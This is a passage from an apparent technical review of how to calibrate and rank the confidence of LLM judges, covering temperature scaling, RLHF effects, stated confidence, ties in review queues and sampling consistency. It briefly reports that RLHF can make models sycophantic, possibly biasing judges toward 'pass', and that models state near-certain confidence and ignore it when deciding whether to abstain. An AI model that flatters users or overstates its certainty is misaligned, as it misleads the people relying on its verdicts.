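| After scaling with T = 2.5 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| **Uneven shift:** reward gaps of 0.2 and 1.0, β = 0.25 | 0.899 | 0.988 |
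| After scaling with T = 4 | 0.633 | 0.750 |

Uniform sharpening makes both verdicts look too certain, but item 2 still looks less certain than item 1, so a reviewer still sees it first. Dividing the logits by 2.5 restores the original probabilities exactly. The uneven shift makes item 2 look more certain than item 1, and no temperature can reverse that, because temperature scaling preserves the order of the items.

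An uneven shift can improve the ranking if the reward tends to be higher for correct verdicts, because those verdicts then gain the most confidence. It harms the ranking when the reward depends on something else, such as tone or length.

Tuning might also add the same amount to the log-odds of "pass" on every item. Adding 2 would raise the confidence of a pass from 0.60 to 0.917 and lower that of a fail from 0.90 to 0.549. This changes the order of the queue, which subtracting the constant would restore but temperature scaling would not. With enough labelled verdicts, it is therefore worth fitting an offset as well as a slope. The fit has to use the log-odds of "pass", because you can't tell from the confidence alone which verdict it belongs to.

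With two labels, temperature scaling also never lowers confidence in the chosen label below 0.5, so it can't correct a signal in which higher confidence goes with lower accuracy, as Qi and colleagues found with token probabilities on SummEval.

With more than two labels, even applying the same temperature to every item can change how the items rank by confidence. Suppose one item has label probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, and another has 0.45, 0.275 and 0.275. The first item ranks higher, with a top probability of 0.50 against 0.45. At $T = 0.5$, which squares the probabilities before renormalising them, the top probabilities become 0.51 and 0.57, so the second item ranks higher.

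### Early evidence of overconfidence

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) found that their largest pre-trained models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. Models trained with RLHF to be helpful and harmless looked badly miscalibrated, but simply setting the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three different evaluations.

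The same temperature worked on all three, which suggests that the sharpening was close to uniform. Sharpening of that strength turns a reference probability of 0.60 into 0.73 and one of 0.95 into more than 0.999. But the evidence is calibration curves, which average over many items, so individual items could have changed rank without altering the curves. Kadavath and colleagues called this a quick experiment and warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might damage calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature can't fix.

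OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report compared the model's calibration before and after post-training, and it became the usual citation for the claim that RLHF harms calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the reports for nine newer model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Evidence on current models therefore has to come from outside researchers, who can compare training stages only where a developer has released the earlier checkpoints.

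Before its main experiments on stated confidence, *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) compared Llama-2-70B's log-probabilities with and without RLHF. RLHF generally made them worse on both ECE and a measure the paper calls AUC, the area under the curve of accuracy against coverage. This AUC depends on the model's accuracy as well as on how well its confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. If a judge gives every verdict the same confidence, its AUC is 0.80 when it is right 80% of the time and 0.90 when it is right 90% of the time, although its confidence doesn't help identify errors in either case. A lower AUC after RLHF could therefore come from worse ranking, more wrong answers or both.

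Tian and colleagues also tried temperature scaling, with less success than Kadavath and colleagues. For the RLHF version of Llama-2-70B, scaling reduced ECE from 0.151 to 0.124 on trivia questions, from 0.266 to 0.189 on science questions and from 0.405 to 0.361 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. But they estimated the model's probabilities from the share of ten sampled answers that agreed. When all ten agree, the estimate is exactly 1, which no temperature can change. Their result may therefore understate what temperature scaling can do with real token probabilities.

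### Evidence that RLHF is not always to blame

*On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) attributes most of the loss of calibration to instruction tuning, the stage before RLHF. Zhu, Xu and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B on instructions and then applied RLHF, measuring ECE on next-word prediction, factual completions and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects. Instruction tuning generally made calibration worse, and longer training made it worse still. Three epochs of RLHF did not make it significantly worse.

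Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a set of instructions and replies generated by an OpenAI model, harmed calibration more than fine-tuning on OpenAssistant, a set written by volunteers. Zhu and colleagues suggest that OpenAssistant did less harm because its data were more varied. After one epoch on OpenAssistant, the model was better calibrated on MMLU than the original LLaMA, but the advantage disappeared with further training.

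Zhu and colleagues' finding about RLHF may reflect LoRA as much as RLHF. To save computation, they ran RLHF with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. In their instruction-tuning experiments, calibration error grew only slightly from epoch to epoch with LoRA, while full fine-tuning made calibration visibly worse.

Mukobi and colleagues also started from LLaMA-7B and found that the effect of RLHF depended on the starting point. They measured calibration on MMLU as the mean squared distance between the calibration curve and the diagonal, so lower is better. Their own method, SuperHF, replaces reinforcement learning with supervised training on the model's highest-scoring replies.

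| Starting model | Before | After RLHF | After SuperHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 0.0212 | 0.0162 | 0.0158 |
| LLaMA-7B with instruction tuning | 0.0081 | 0.0102 | 0.0050 |

RLHF improved calibration from the first starting point and worsened it from the second. The reward it was optimising rose much more in the second run than in the first, where it did not rise significantly. This fits the log-odds formula, in which stronger optimisation produces larger shifts, although two runs are weak evidence.

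The worsening was also small. The square roots of the two errors are 0.090 and 0.101, so the typical distance from the diagonal grew by about one percentage point. Instruction tuning had a larger effect, in the opposite direction to Zhu and colleagues' general finding. The instructions here came from Dolly, another dataset written by people, which somewhat supports the view that the type of data matters.

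### Newer tests by training stage

*The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) measured the average entropy of a model's token distributions at three stages of training. Entropy falls as probability concentrates on fewer tokens, reaching zero when one token is certain. The average was 1.175 nats in the base model, 1.055 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.776 after DPO. About 70% of the total fall came from DPO, which suggests that preference training was the main cause of the sharpening, at least for this model.

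The figures come from a single-author preprint, and average entropy doesn't measure whether right answers still rank above wrong ones. Liu does measure this ranking in tuned models, where entropy had an AUROC of 0.724 for detecting errors on school mathematics problems but only about 0.52 on TruthfulQA. Some signal remained on the mathematics problems, but we would need the same measure on the base model to know how much there was before tuning.

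The clearest case of good ranking with poor calibration is *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026), an Amazon paper that tested five open models on seven tasks. On four tasks, confidence was the normalised probability of the answer label. On the other three, the model answered a question and then judged, in response to a second prompt, whether the answer was correct. Confidence was the normalised probability of "Yes". Averaged over the tasks, the models' AUROCs ranged from 0.749 to 0.810 and their ECEs from 0.111 to 0.256. Token probabilities separated right from wrong answers fairly well, but most were too extreme to be read as the chance that an answer was correct.

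They also trained one of the models, Qwen3-4B, in three ways on the same data. Supervised fine-tuning raised its average AUROC from 0.806 to 0.879 and cut its ECE from 0.163 to 0.034, while DPO and GRPO (a form of reinforcement learning) made its confidence less reliable. Because all three methods used the same data, this is stronger evidence about the training objective than a comparison of unrelated models. But Qwen3-4B had already gone through reinforcement learning, so the experiment measures the effect of further training and can't show how much the original reinforcement learning weakened the model's confidence ranking.

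The training data for supervised fine-tuning covered all seven benchmarks, including the prompts that asked whether an answer was correct. The rise in AUROC may therefore come from learning the tasks and have little to do with undoing the effects of reinforcement learning. Even so, labelled training raised AUROC on the yes-or-no tasks, which temperature scaling would have left unchanged.

Xie, Liu and Yao argue that reinforcement learning is fundamentally at odds with calibration, because repeated updates push the model towards certainty in any reply with a slight advantage. That is true without a KL penalty, but a KL penalty limits the shift to a finite size. GLM4-9B is a possible exception in their own results. Its ECE was between 0.016 and 0.086 on the four label tasks, which is good for a model without any calibration correction. They write that nearly all modern models finish training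 with reinforcement learning. If GLM4-9B did too, the damage to calibration depends on how a developer carries out that training.

Xiao and colleagues found the same kind of variation. They chose four models that had been trained with RLHF or DPO and were notably poorly calibrated. They excluded the official Llama-3.1-8B because its calibration was already decent, and instead used a version that other researchers had trained with DPO. Their figures therefore show how bad calibration can become rather than how bad it typically is.

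### Repairs beyond a single temperature

Using a single temperature assumes that every prediction needs the same correction. In *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) added one small layer that uses the model's internal state to predict a separate temperature for each token. They trained it to raise the probability of the correct token when the model's first choice was right, and to spread the probability evenly over all tokens when it was wrong.

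For Llama-2-7B-Chat on MMLU, ECE was 0.298 without correction, 0.270 with a single temperature and 0.125 with adaptive temperatures. On TruthfulQA, the figures were 0.507, 0.492 and 0.197. The single temperature helped so little partly because the researchers fitted it to all the tokens in a general set of chat replies, and few of those tokens carry an answer. A judge's temperature should therefore be fitted to verdict tokens alone.

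Because the temperature differs between items, this method can reorder them and could in principle repair an uneven shift. The paper reports ECE and Brier scores but no AUROC. Comparing the Brier scores with those of a constant confidence equal to the model's accuracy gives some indication of whether the method helps distinguish right answers from wrong ones. On MMLU, where Llama-2-7B-Chat was right 47.4% of the time, the adaptive method scored 0.227, better than the constant's 0.249. On TruthfulQA, where the model was right 32.2% of the time, the adaptive method scored 0.264, worse than the constant's 0.218, even though ECE had fallen by a large amount. The method also requires access to the model's internal state, so it can't be used with judges that are available only through an API.

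Xiao and colleagues' calibration-aware fine-tuning instead continues training the model on 3,000 multiple-choice questions with known answers, so that it learns the subject and becomes less sure of wrong answers. The table shows ECE on 2,000 new questions from the same three sources and on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions not used in training.

| Model | Same sources: no repair | Temperature | Fine-tuning | ARC-Challenge: no repair | Temperature | Fine-tuning |
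|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Tulu | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.069 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 0.085 | 0.022 | 0.033 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 0.133 | 0.116 | 0.023 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 0.132 | 0.099 | 0.042 |

Scaling with a single temperature removed 42% to 60% of the error on questions like those used to fit it. Fine-tuning did better on those questions for all four models. On ARC-Challenge, the two methods were about equal for Llama, temperature scaling was better for Vicuna, and fine-tuning was far better for the other two. Temperature scaling takes much less compute and needs only the log-probabilities, so it is sensible to try first.

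Xiao and colleagues also give an account of when training can restore calibration. They define a target model as the most accurate one that current methods could produce with an ECE of zero. A model less accurate than the target is in the "calibratable" regime, where training can bring its ECE to zero without lowering its accuracy. A model more accurate than the target is in the "non-calibratable" regime, where some calibration error must remain. In both regimes, the error summed up in class-wise ECE, which checks every option's probability and not only the top one, can be at most twice the gap in accuracy for a well-trained model:

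$$\text{ECE} \le 2\,\lvert \text{accuracy of target} - \text{accuracy of model} \rvert$$

They place most preference-tuned models in the first regime, because their fine-tuning improved calibration without reducing accuracy. To reach the second regime, they also trained the models on the text of the questions. For Llama-3.1-8B-Tulu, this raised accuracy from 62% to 83% on new questions from the same sources, but only from 78% to 80% on ARC-Challenge. ECE on the new questions from the same sources was 0.090, much worse than with the simpler fine-tuning, even though the training included a penalty for miscalibration. When they trained on that penalty alone, ECE fell almost to zero, but accuracy fell to 25%, the rate for random guessing among four options.

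The theory is of limited practical use, because nobody knows the target's accuracy, as Xiao and colleagues acknowledge. The limit concerns probabilities that the model itself produces, but a developer who calibrates a judge's confidence afterwards can always reach an ECE of zero on a given sample by giving every judgment the same suitably chosen confidence, like signal A in the earlier example.

### From answers to verdicts

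Most of these experiments tested models on questions with known answers. A judge's label probabilities are also a distribution over a few tokens, so fine-tuning probably sharpens them similarly when the judge answers without reasoning first. When the judge does reason first, the reasoning alone can push the verdict token's probability close to 1, and a temperature fitted to direct verdicts won't correctly calibrate verdicts that follow reasoning.

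The closest test to judging is the yes-or-no check in Xie, Liu and Yao's experiment, where a model grades its own answers. GLM4-9B's average ECE was 0.041 on the four label tasks but 0.205 on the three grading tasks. Qwen3-4B's two averages were almost the same, at 0.165 and 0.161. A model that is well calibrated when answering multiple-choice questions may therefore be poorly calibrated as a judge.

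The AUROC on the grading tasks also measures something slightly different from what a review queue needs. It compares the probability of "Yes" for right and wrong answers, which shows how well the model grades. A review queue needs the model's confidence in its verdict, which can be high for a "No" as well as a "Yes". A judge that gives every right answer a 0.95 probability of "Yes" and every wrong answer 0.90 has an AUROC of 1, yet it passes every wrong answer with a confidence of 0.90.

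The model probably wasn't well calibrated as a judge before preference fine-tuning either. When Kadavath and colleagues asked their pre-trained models, without giving examples, whether an answer the model itself had proposed was true, the probabilities were poorly calibrated and typically close to 0.5. Adding examples to the prompt improved calibration more than AUROC. So a base model is not a reliable standard for how well calibrated verdicts should be, and a tuned judge's poor calibration may not come from the tuning.

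"Pass" and "fail" also differ from the letters A to D in a multiple-choice test because they have a meaning outside the question. A reward model that learned from people's reactions to chat replies may score the more agreeable label higher. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that RLHF can increase sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user. In a judge, this could appear as the constant push towards "pass" described earlier, which a temperature can't remove. This is a conjecture, but it is easy to check on labelled verdicts. If the judge's errors are mostly wrong passes and its correct fails have low confidence, a fitted offset should help.

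Overconfidence may also depend on where the answer appears in the conversation. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite evidence that instruction-tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own output than in the same answer supplied by the user. A judge usually reads the answer in the user's prompt, which should reduce this effect. That reduction doesn't apply when a model grades its own reply later in the same conversation, so a temperature fitted in one setup may be wrong for the other.

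## Asking the judge to state its confidence

A developer can also prompt the judge to state how sure it is, as a number or phrase next to its verdict. This stated, or verbalized, confidence adds only a few tokens and works with every provider, while access to log-probabilities has shrunk. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini models stopped returning log-probabilities with version 3.0 Pro. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 return at most five alternatives per token, down from 20 for GPT-4.1.

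Models tend to state high confidence whether or not they are right, and they use so few different numbers that many verdicts share the same one. A developer can use labelled verdicts to correct numbers that are too high, but no correction can separate two verdicts that both came with "95%".

### Ways of asking

Most prompts ask for a number from 0 to 100. *Calibrating LLM Judges* also tries a scale from 0 to 1, and compares asking the judge how confident it is with asking how likely its answer is to be correct. Shorter scales are common too. The prompts in *Examining LLMs' Uncertainty Expression Towards Questions Outside Parametric Knowledge* (2023) include a rating from 0 to 10 and a choice among confidence categories.

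Categories such as "likely" or "almost certain" need converting into numbers before they can go into a queue with other signals. Tian and colleagues, who introduced several of these formats in a 2023 paper, tried two conversions. One used the probabilities that 123 people gave for each phrase in a survey. The other used how often the model was right when it chose that phrase on a separate set of questions.

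Another option is to prompt the judge for a probability for every label, which makes it consider the labels it doesn't choose. These probabilities may need rescaling because, according to *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026), the confidences that models state for several candidates often sum to more than 1. If a judge gives 0.9 to "pass" and 0.3 to "fail", dividing 0.9 by the total of 1.2 gives a confidence of 0.75 in the pass.

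The judge's stated confidence can depend only on the text before it, so where it appears in the output matters. Some judge prompts ask for JSON with the verdict first, then the confidence, then an explanation. Unless the model reasons before it starts the JSON, any doubt in the explanation can't affect the confidence. Putting the reasoning first fixes this, as does asking for the confidence in a second turn.

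### What the number can add and what it can lose

A reasoning trace usually includes a verdict but no confidence score, so the model has to produce the score from everything it has written, including any doubts.

In one example from *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) cut off a model's reasoning at each token and made it state an answer and its confidence. The model gave the correct answer, "Cleisthenes", at every point, but its confidence rose when it recalled a supporting fact, fell when it considered Pericles, and rose again when it rejected him.

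*Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) suggests that reasoning can make a label's token probability less useful for finding errors. Qwen3-32B labeled texts from four datasets with and without reasoning. The AUROC of the label's token probability was 0.623 without reasoning and 0.529 with it, while the AUROC of the stated confidence hardly changed, from 0.661 to 0.659.

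Studies of models' internal states also suggest that stated confidence reflects more than token probability. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes a study in which models were found to compute a confidence while answering and retrieve it when asked. This stored information explained variation in stated confidence that token log-probabilities did not.

But the number is still generated text, and models generate some numbers more often than others. A model might have a finely graded estimate and still print "95" for most items. The same paper reports that instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time. It also cites a finding by Miao and Ungar (2026) that the internal signals for calibration and for stated confidence point in unrelated directions. A model may therefore have information about its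 own errors that its stated confidence doesn't reflect.

### The first results, from 2023 and 2024

Tian and colleagues argued for asking the model to state its confidence. They compared stated confidence with the share of ten sampled answers that agreed, a baseline closer to sampling consistency than to token probability. For GPT-4, using stated confidence instead of this baseline reduced expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.078 to 0.024 on trivia questions, from 0.219 to 0.201 on science questions and from 0.445 to 0.350 on TruthfulQA.

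Better calibration did not always bring better ranking. On trivia, Llama-2-70B-Chat's ECE fell from 0.151 to 0.071, but the area under its accuracy-coverage curve also fell, from 0.865 to 0.793. Claude 1's ECE fell from 0.074 to 0.049, and its area fell from 0.915 to 0.839. Some of the drop in area may reflect lower accuracy, since the baseline could pick the most common of ten answers.

The table shows how much the format mattered for ChatGPT on the science questions. The last column gives the same area, so higher is better.

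| Format | ECE | Area |
|---|---|---|
| One answer with a number | 0.234 | 0.744 |
| Two answers, each with a number | 0.132 | 0.766 |
| Four answers, each with a number | 0.065 | 0.763 |
| Phrase, converted by the survey | 0.166 | 0.703 |
| Phrase, converted by measured accuracy | 0.064 | 0.674 |
| One answer, number in a second turn | 0.340 | 0.677 |
| Reasoning and answer, number in a second turn | 0.323 | 0.683 |

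Confidence phrases converted to numbers using their measured accuracy had the lowest ECE but also the smallest area under the curve. Asking for more answers cut ECE by almost three-quarters but barely changed the area. Choosing a format by ECE alone could therefore easily produce a worse review queue.

*Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2024) is usually cited for the opposite view, that models are persistently overconfident. According to the summary in *Hearsay or Fact?*, most stated values were between 80% and 100%, and most were multiples of five. Xiong, Hu and colleagues also found that asking for several guesses reduced calibration error. The two papers are compatible, because a stated number can be closer to the truth than the share of agreeing samples and still be much too high.

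### Reasoning models and newer judges

In Tian and colleagues' experiments, reasoning before answering did not improve stated confidence. Models trained to reason at length seem to behave differently. Yoon and colleagues compared six of them with non-reasoning counterparts on six sets of questions, asking each model to choose one of ten labelled ranges, from "almost no chance (0–0.1)" to "almost certain (0.9–1.0)". The reasoning models did better on every measure of confidence in 33 of the 36 comparisons. (In the preprint's tables, two of the six, QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode, have identical results throughout. One row may be a copying error.)

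On trivia questions, Qwen2.5-32B put more than 80% of its answers in the top two confidence ranges. R1-Distill-Qwen, a reasoning model built on it, used more of the scale and had an ECE of 0.042, compared with 0.129 for Qwen2.5-32B. Its AUROC was only slightly higher, at 0.782 compared with 0.769. On the non-mathematical questions of SuperGPQA, a hard multiple-choice test, the reasoning model improved the Brier score from 0.416 to 0.305, but AUROC only rose from 0.522 to 0.537, still close to chance. The change was mostly lower confidence across all questions. Ranking improved more for another pair, with a trivia AUROC of 0.675 for GLM-4 and 0.777 for GLM-Z1.

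The three exceptions were cases where a non-reasoning model had the higher AUROC. Yoon and colleagues found that these models tended to state 95% confidence when the answer they had worked out was among the options, and 85% when it wasn't and they had to pick the closest. The paper calls this an unearned advantage. It would still be useful for human review, since even two values make a good review queue if most of the errors have the lower one. But a judge choosing between pass and fail doesn't get this kind of clue from the options.

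Hsiao tested judges directly by asking for a true-or-false verdict and a confidence from 0 to 100, with a rubric that explained the scale. Hsiao then added to the prompt a warning that the judge had been overconfident in the past and an instruction to argue for both verdicts before deciding. The main test used ten commercial models and 2,700 items from AggreFact, a collection of tasks on whether a text is faithful to its source.

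With both additions, ECE fell from 11.2% to 4.4% for GPT-4.1, from 12.7% to 9.1% for GPT-5.4 and from 13.1% to 11.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The warning accounted for nearly all of the reduction, and arguing both sides had almost no effect on ECE by itself. On average, the two additions together lowered balanced accuracy by 1.8 percentage points for the older models and raised it by 0.7 for the newer ones. Hsiao calls the older group "pre-2025", although it includes GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which came out in April and June 2025.

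A warning that makes the judge lower its confidence has roughly the same effect as a fitted curve. It needs no labels, but it gives no control over the size of the correction. The additions also spread the confidences over more of the scale, which could break ties. Hsiao's six measures don't include AUROC, so it is unclear whether the extra spread puts more of the wrong verdicts near the bottom.

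Hsiao concludes that stated confidence now works better than token probabilities for judging. The comparison covers four GPT models and measures how well each score agrees with experts' ratings of summaries, especially on the more subjective criteria. A score can track the quality of summaries without showing which verdicts are wrong. The token-probability prompt also asked for a rating on a scale, while the other methods' prompts asked for a true-or-false verdict.

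### When the budget ends inside a tie

Stated confidence can leave many answers tied. Merdjanovska and colleagues asked Qwen3-32B to label 872 film-review sentences from the SST-2 dataset as positive or negative and to state its confidence from 0 to 100. It used only eight values (60, 65, 70, 75, 85, 90, 95 and 98) and gave 95 for more than half of the sentences. With reasoning, the five most common values still covered 89% of answers on average across four datasets, compared with 92% without it. On a scale from 0 to 9, most confidence scores for the SST-2 sentences were 8 or 9.

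To see what this does to a queue, take an invented judge that makes 1,000 verdicts, 100 of them wrong:

| Stated confidence | Verdicts | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 75% or lower | 40 | 20 |
| 85% | 160 | 40 |
| 90% | 250 | 20 |
| 95% | 550 | 20 |

A 10% review budget allows 100 checks. Reviewers spend the first 40 on the lowest-confidence group and find 20 errors. The other 60 have to come from the 160 verdicts tied at 85%, which include 40 errors. If the team picks them at random, it can expect to find 60 × 40/160 = 15 more errors, for a total of 35. The total will usually be between 30 and 40, but it could be anywhere from 20 to 60.

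No confidence cutoff uses exactly the 100 available checks. Reviewing everything below 85% uses 40, and reviewing everything at 85% or below takes 200. Software that sorts the queue may also leave the 160 items tied at 85% in their original order, so if the file is sorted by customer, reviewers will keep seeing the same customers' items. Shuffling the tied items avoids this. Sorting them by a second signal, such as token probability, is better if that signal helps separate wrong judgments from correct ones within the tied group.

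### How ties distort published comparisons

Ties also affect how papers score confidence signals. Many papers report the area under an accuracy-rejection curve, which plots the accuracy of the accepted answers against the share rejected. A signal with eight values gives only eight measured points, so researchers have to decide how to join them. Linear interpolation draws straight lines between the points, while stepwise interpolation keeps accuracy at its last value until the next cutoff.

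The choice of interpolation method matters most for signals with the fewest distinct values. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time and always states the same confidence. Its curve has one measured point, an accuracy of 0.70 with nothing rejected, and one set by convention, an accuracy of 1 with everything rejected. A straight line between them gives an area of 0.85. Stepwise interpolation gives 0.70, the same as rejecting answers at random, because identical confidence scores can't rank the answers.

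Merdjanovska and colleagues computed both versions for five signals from Qwen3-32B, averaged over the four datasets:

| Signal | Linear | Rank | Stepwise | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among four samples | 0.808 | 1 | 0.683 | 5 |
| Stated confidence | 0.758 | 2 | 0.713 | 4 |
| Stated confidence for two labels | 0.757 | 3 | 0.731 | 2 |
| Mean stated confidence over four samples | 0.741 | 4 | 0.734 | 1 |
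| Token probability | 0.723 | 5 | 0.723 | 3 |

On the same data, changing the interpolation rule moved agreement among four samples from the best signal to the worst. Token probability, which has almost no ties, kept the same score. Papers that rank signals by area under the curve should therefore state which rule they used. Merdjanovska and colleagues found linear interpolation in the published code of several such papers.

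They recommend the stepwise rule, which is right for a system that can only set a cutoff but too pessimistic for a team that splits tied groups at random. As such a team rejects verdicts from a group with many errors, the accuracy of the remaining verdicts rises gradually, though by less than linear interpolation predicts. Linear interpolation is badly wrong in the top group, where it rises to 1 even though rejecting verdicts at random leaves accuracy unchanged on average. With only four samples per item, the top group is probably large, which would explain most of the 12.5-point drop.

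### Weighting each digit by its probability

When a model writes "95", it also assigned probabilities to other digits at both positions. Merdjanovska and colleagues use these to break ties, replacing the printed number with an expected value:

$$c = \sum_{d=1}^{9} d\,(10\,t_d + u_d)$$

Here $t_d$ is the probability the model gave to $d$ as the tens digit, and $u_d$ is the probability it gave to $d$ as the units digit. Suppose a judge states 95% for two verdicts, with these probabilities:

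| | Tens digit | Units digit | Weighted confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict 1 | 9: 0.70, 8: 0.25, 7: 0.05 | 5: 0.80, 0: 0.15, 8: 0.05 | 86.5 + 4.4 = 90.9 |
| Verdict 2 | 9: 0.95, 8: 0.05 | 5: 0.90, 8: 0.10 | 89.5 + 5.3 = 94.8 |

The verdicts no longer tie, and a reviewer would see verdict 1 first.

The formula is an approximation because it uses the units-digit probabilities calculated after the 9 the model printed, which might differ after an 8. An exact calculation would need another pass through the model for each possible tens digit. The method also requires each digit to be its own token, which is not true of every model, and the formula does not account for a confidence of 100.

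On SST-2, weighting raised the number of distinct values from 8 to 630. Across the four datasets, it raised the stepwise area from 0.713 to 0.736, but AUROC only from 0.661 to 0.670. AUROC in effect breaks ties at random, so its smaller gain is the better guide for a team that already shuffles its ties. The gain in stepwise area includes the benefit of having more cutoffs to choose from.

The paper's main example also looks less impressive if tied answers can be split at random. With the eight original values, rejecting 205 of the 872 answers left an accuracy of 97.9%, and the next cutoff rejected 345 and left 98.7%. A system using cutoffs therefore has to reject about 40% of the answers to reach 98%, while digit weighting reached it by rejecting 28.1%. But these figures imply that the 140 tied answers between the two cutoffs contained about 7 errors. Rejecting about 22 of those 140 answers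 at random would bring accuracy to 98% on average, for a total rejection rate of 26%.

Digit weighting also needs log-probabilities, so it can't be used with models that don't provide them, which is where stated confidence is most useful. Asking for two labels with a confidence for each had a higher AUROC (0.689) without needing log-probabilities, but it used more tokens. All of these results come from classification tasks: sentiment at two and five levels, question topics, and the relevance of products to searches. A judge grading long answers might produce different ties.

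### Overconfident judges on hard pairs

*Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2026, first released in 2025) tested 14 models as judges on JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs of answers on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. In each pair, one answer is correct and the other is subtly wrong. The judge picked an answer and stated its confidence from 0 to 100. The researchers also measured agreement over ten calls and, where they could, token probabilities.

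| Judge | Accuracy | ECE of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 77.4% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 76.9% | 12.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.3% | 18.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.1% | 26.4% |
| GPT-4o | 49.7% | 39.3% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 20.3% | 74.2% |

The more accurate judges were also better calibrated. For six of the eight models with token probabilities, stated confidence had a lower ECE than token-probability confidence. But the paper doesn't explain its accuracy figures. Mistral-Nemo was right only a fifth of the time, when guessing between two answers should be right about half the time. If the scoring was stricter than the prompt implies, for example by requiring the judge to choose the same answer in both presentation orders, part of the measured overconfidence comes from the scoring.

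Tian, Han and colleagues argue that ECE neglects the extremes of the scale, where a system accepts or discards verdicts automatically. They propose the TH-Score, which looks only at verdicts with confidence above 90% or below 10%:

$$\text{TH-Score} = \left(e^{\,\text{accuracy} - 0.5} - 1\right) \times \text{percentage}$$

Accuracy is the share of these verdicts that are right, and the percentage is their share of all verdicts. GPT-4.1 had 38% of its verdicts in these ranges and was right on 83.5% of them. The formula gives 15.1, but the paper reports 7.55. The paper's other scores are also about half of the formula's results.

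A bigger problem is that the TH-Score can reward stated confidence that carries no information. DeepSeek-R1 has a TH-Score of 14.59 in the main table. An equally accurate judge that always stated 95% confidence would score 15.4 on the paper's scale. (Another table gives the 14.59 to Qwen3-235B. With that model's accuracy, always stating 95% would score 15.8.) The formula also gives credit for being right at low confidence, which is the opposite of good calibration.

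The figures behind the score are more useful than the score itself. If GPT-4.1 was right on 63.1% of all verdicts, and on 83.5% of those at the extremes, which made up 38% of the total, it must have been right on about 51% of the rest. So despite an ECE of 26.4%, its stated confidence separated fairly reliable verdicts from ones no better than chance.

One remedy, LLM-as-a-Fuser, gives another model the question, both answers, and the verdicts, confidences and explanations of several judges. This model makes the final choice and states its own confidence. With Qwen3-235B in this role, accuracy was 86.3% and ECE was 6.4%. A majority vote of the judges had 80.0% accuracy and 10.8% ECE. This is a fairer comparison than Qwen3 alone because it uses the same judge calls. Qwen3 overruled the majority 46 times and was right in 34 of those cases.

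The method's accuracy depends heavily on which model does the fusing. GPT-4o overruled the majority 118 times and was right in only 6 of those cases, which lowered accuracy to 49.7%. DeepSeek-R1, one of the best single judges, reached only 68.6% as a fuser. A team would need labelled pairs to check whether its fuser improves on a simple vote.

### Whether models act on the confidence they state

If a judge can state its confidence, a developer might let it decide for itself when to escalate. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested something close to this in January 2026. They told ten models that a right answer earned one point, a wrong one lost $\lambda$ points, and abstaining scored zero. A model with confidence $c$ should answer only if its expected score is at least zero:

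$$c - (1 - c)\lambda \ge 0 \quad \Longleftrightarrow \quad c \ge \frac{\lambda}{1 + \lambda}$$

The threshold is 0.5 for a penalty of 1, 0.91 for a penalty of 10, and 0.99 for a penalty of 100. The questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test, and from two easier sets on science and school mathematics.

The models almost never abstained, even at the highest penalties, and their stated confidence hardly changed with the penalty. On Humanity's Last Exam with penalties of 10 or more, the share of decisions to answer or abstain that matched the model's stated confidence ranged from 12% for DeepSeek-V3.2 in thinking mode to 62% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A model that always claims to be certain and always answers would score 100%, so a high share is not necessarily a good sign. Instructing the models to use their confidence when deciding whether to abstain made almost no difference.

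When the researchers applied the threshold to the stated numbers themselves, every model's score improved. GPT-5-mini's score rose from −0.537 to −0.087, with points divided by $1 + \lambda$. The models were answering questions rather than judging answers, but the result suggests that a judge should only report its confidence, and that ordinary software should compare it with the threshold.

That software needs calibrated numbers. Even with the correct threshold, all ten models still had negative scores on Humanity's Last Exam at the high penalties, so each would have done better by abstaining every time. Their ECEs on these questions ranged from 0.47 to 0.85, which means many wrong answers had a stated confidence high enough to pass the threshold.

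## Agreement across repeated calls to one judge

A developer can also estimate a judge's confidence by running it several times on the same item and counting how often it returns the same verdict. This method, called sampling consistency, needs neither stated confidence nor log-probabilities, so it works with any provider. It finds verdicts that depend on chance, but it assigns full confidence to any mistake the judge makes every time. To expose some of these repeated mistakes, some methods change the prompt between calls, for example by swapping the order of two answers.

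### How to compute it

The judge gets the same prompt $n$ times at a temperature above zero, so that its replies can differ. If $n_v$ of the calls return verdict $v$, the final verdict and its confidence are

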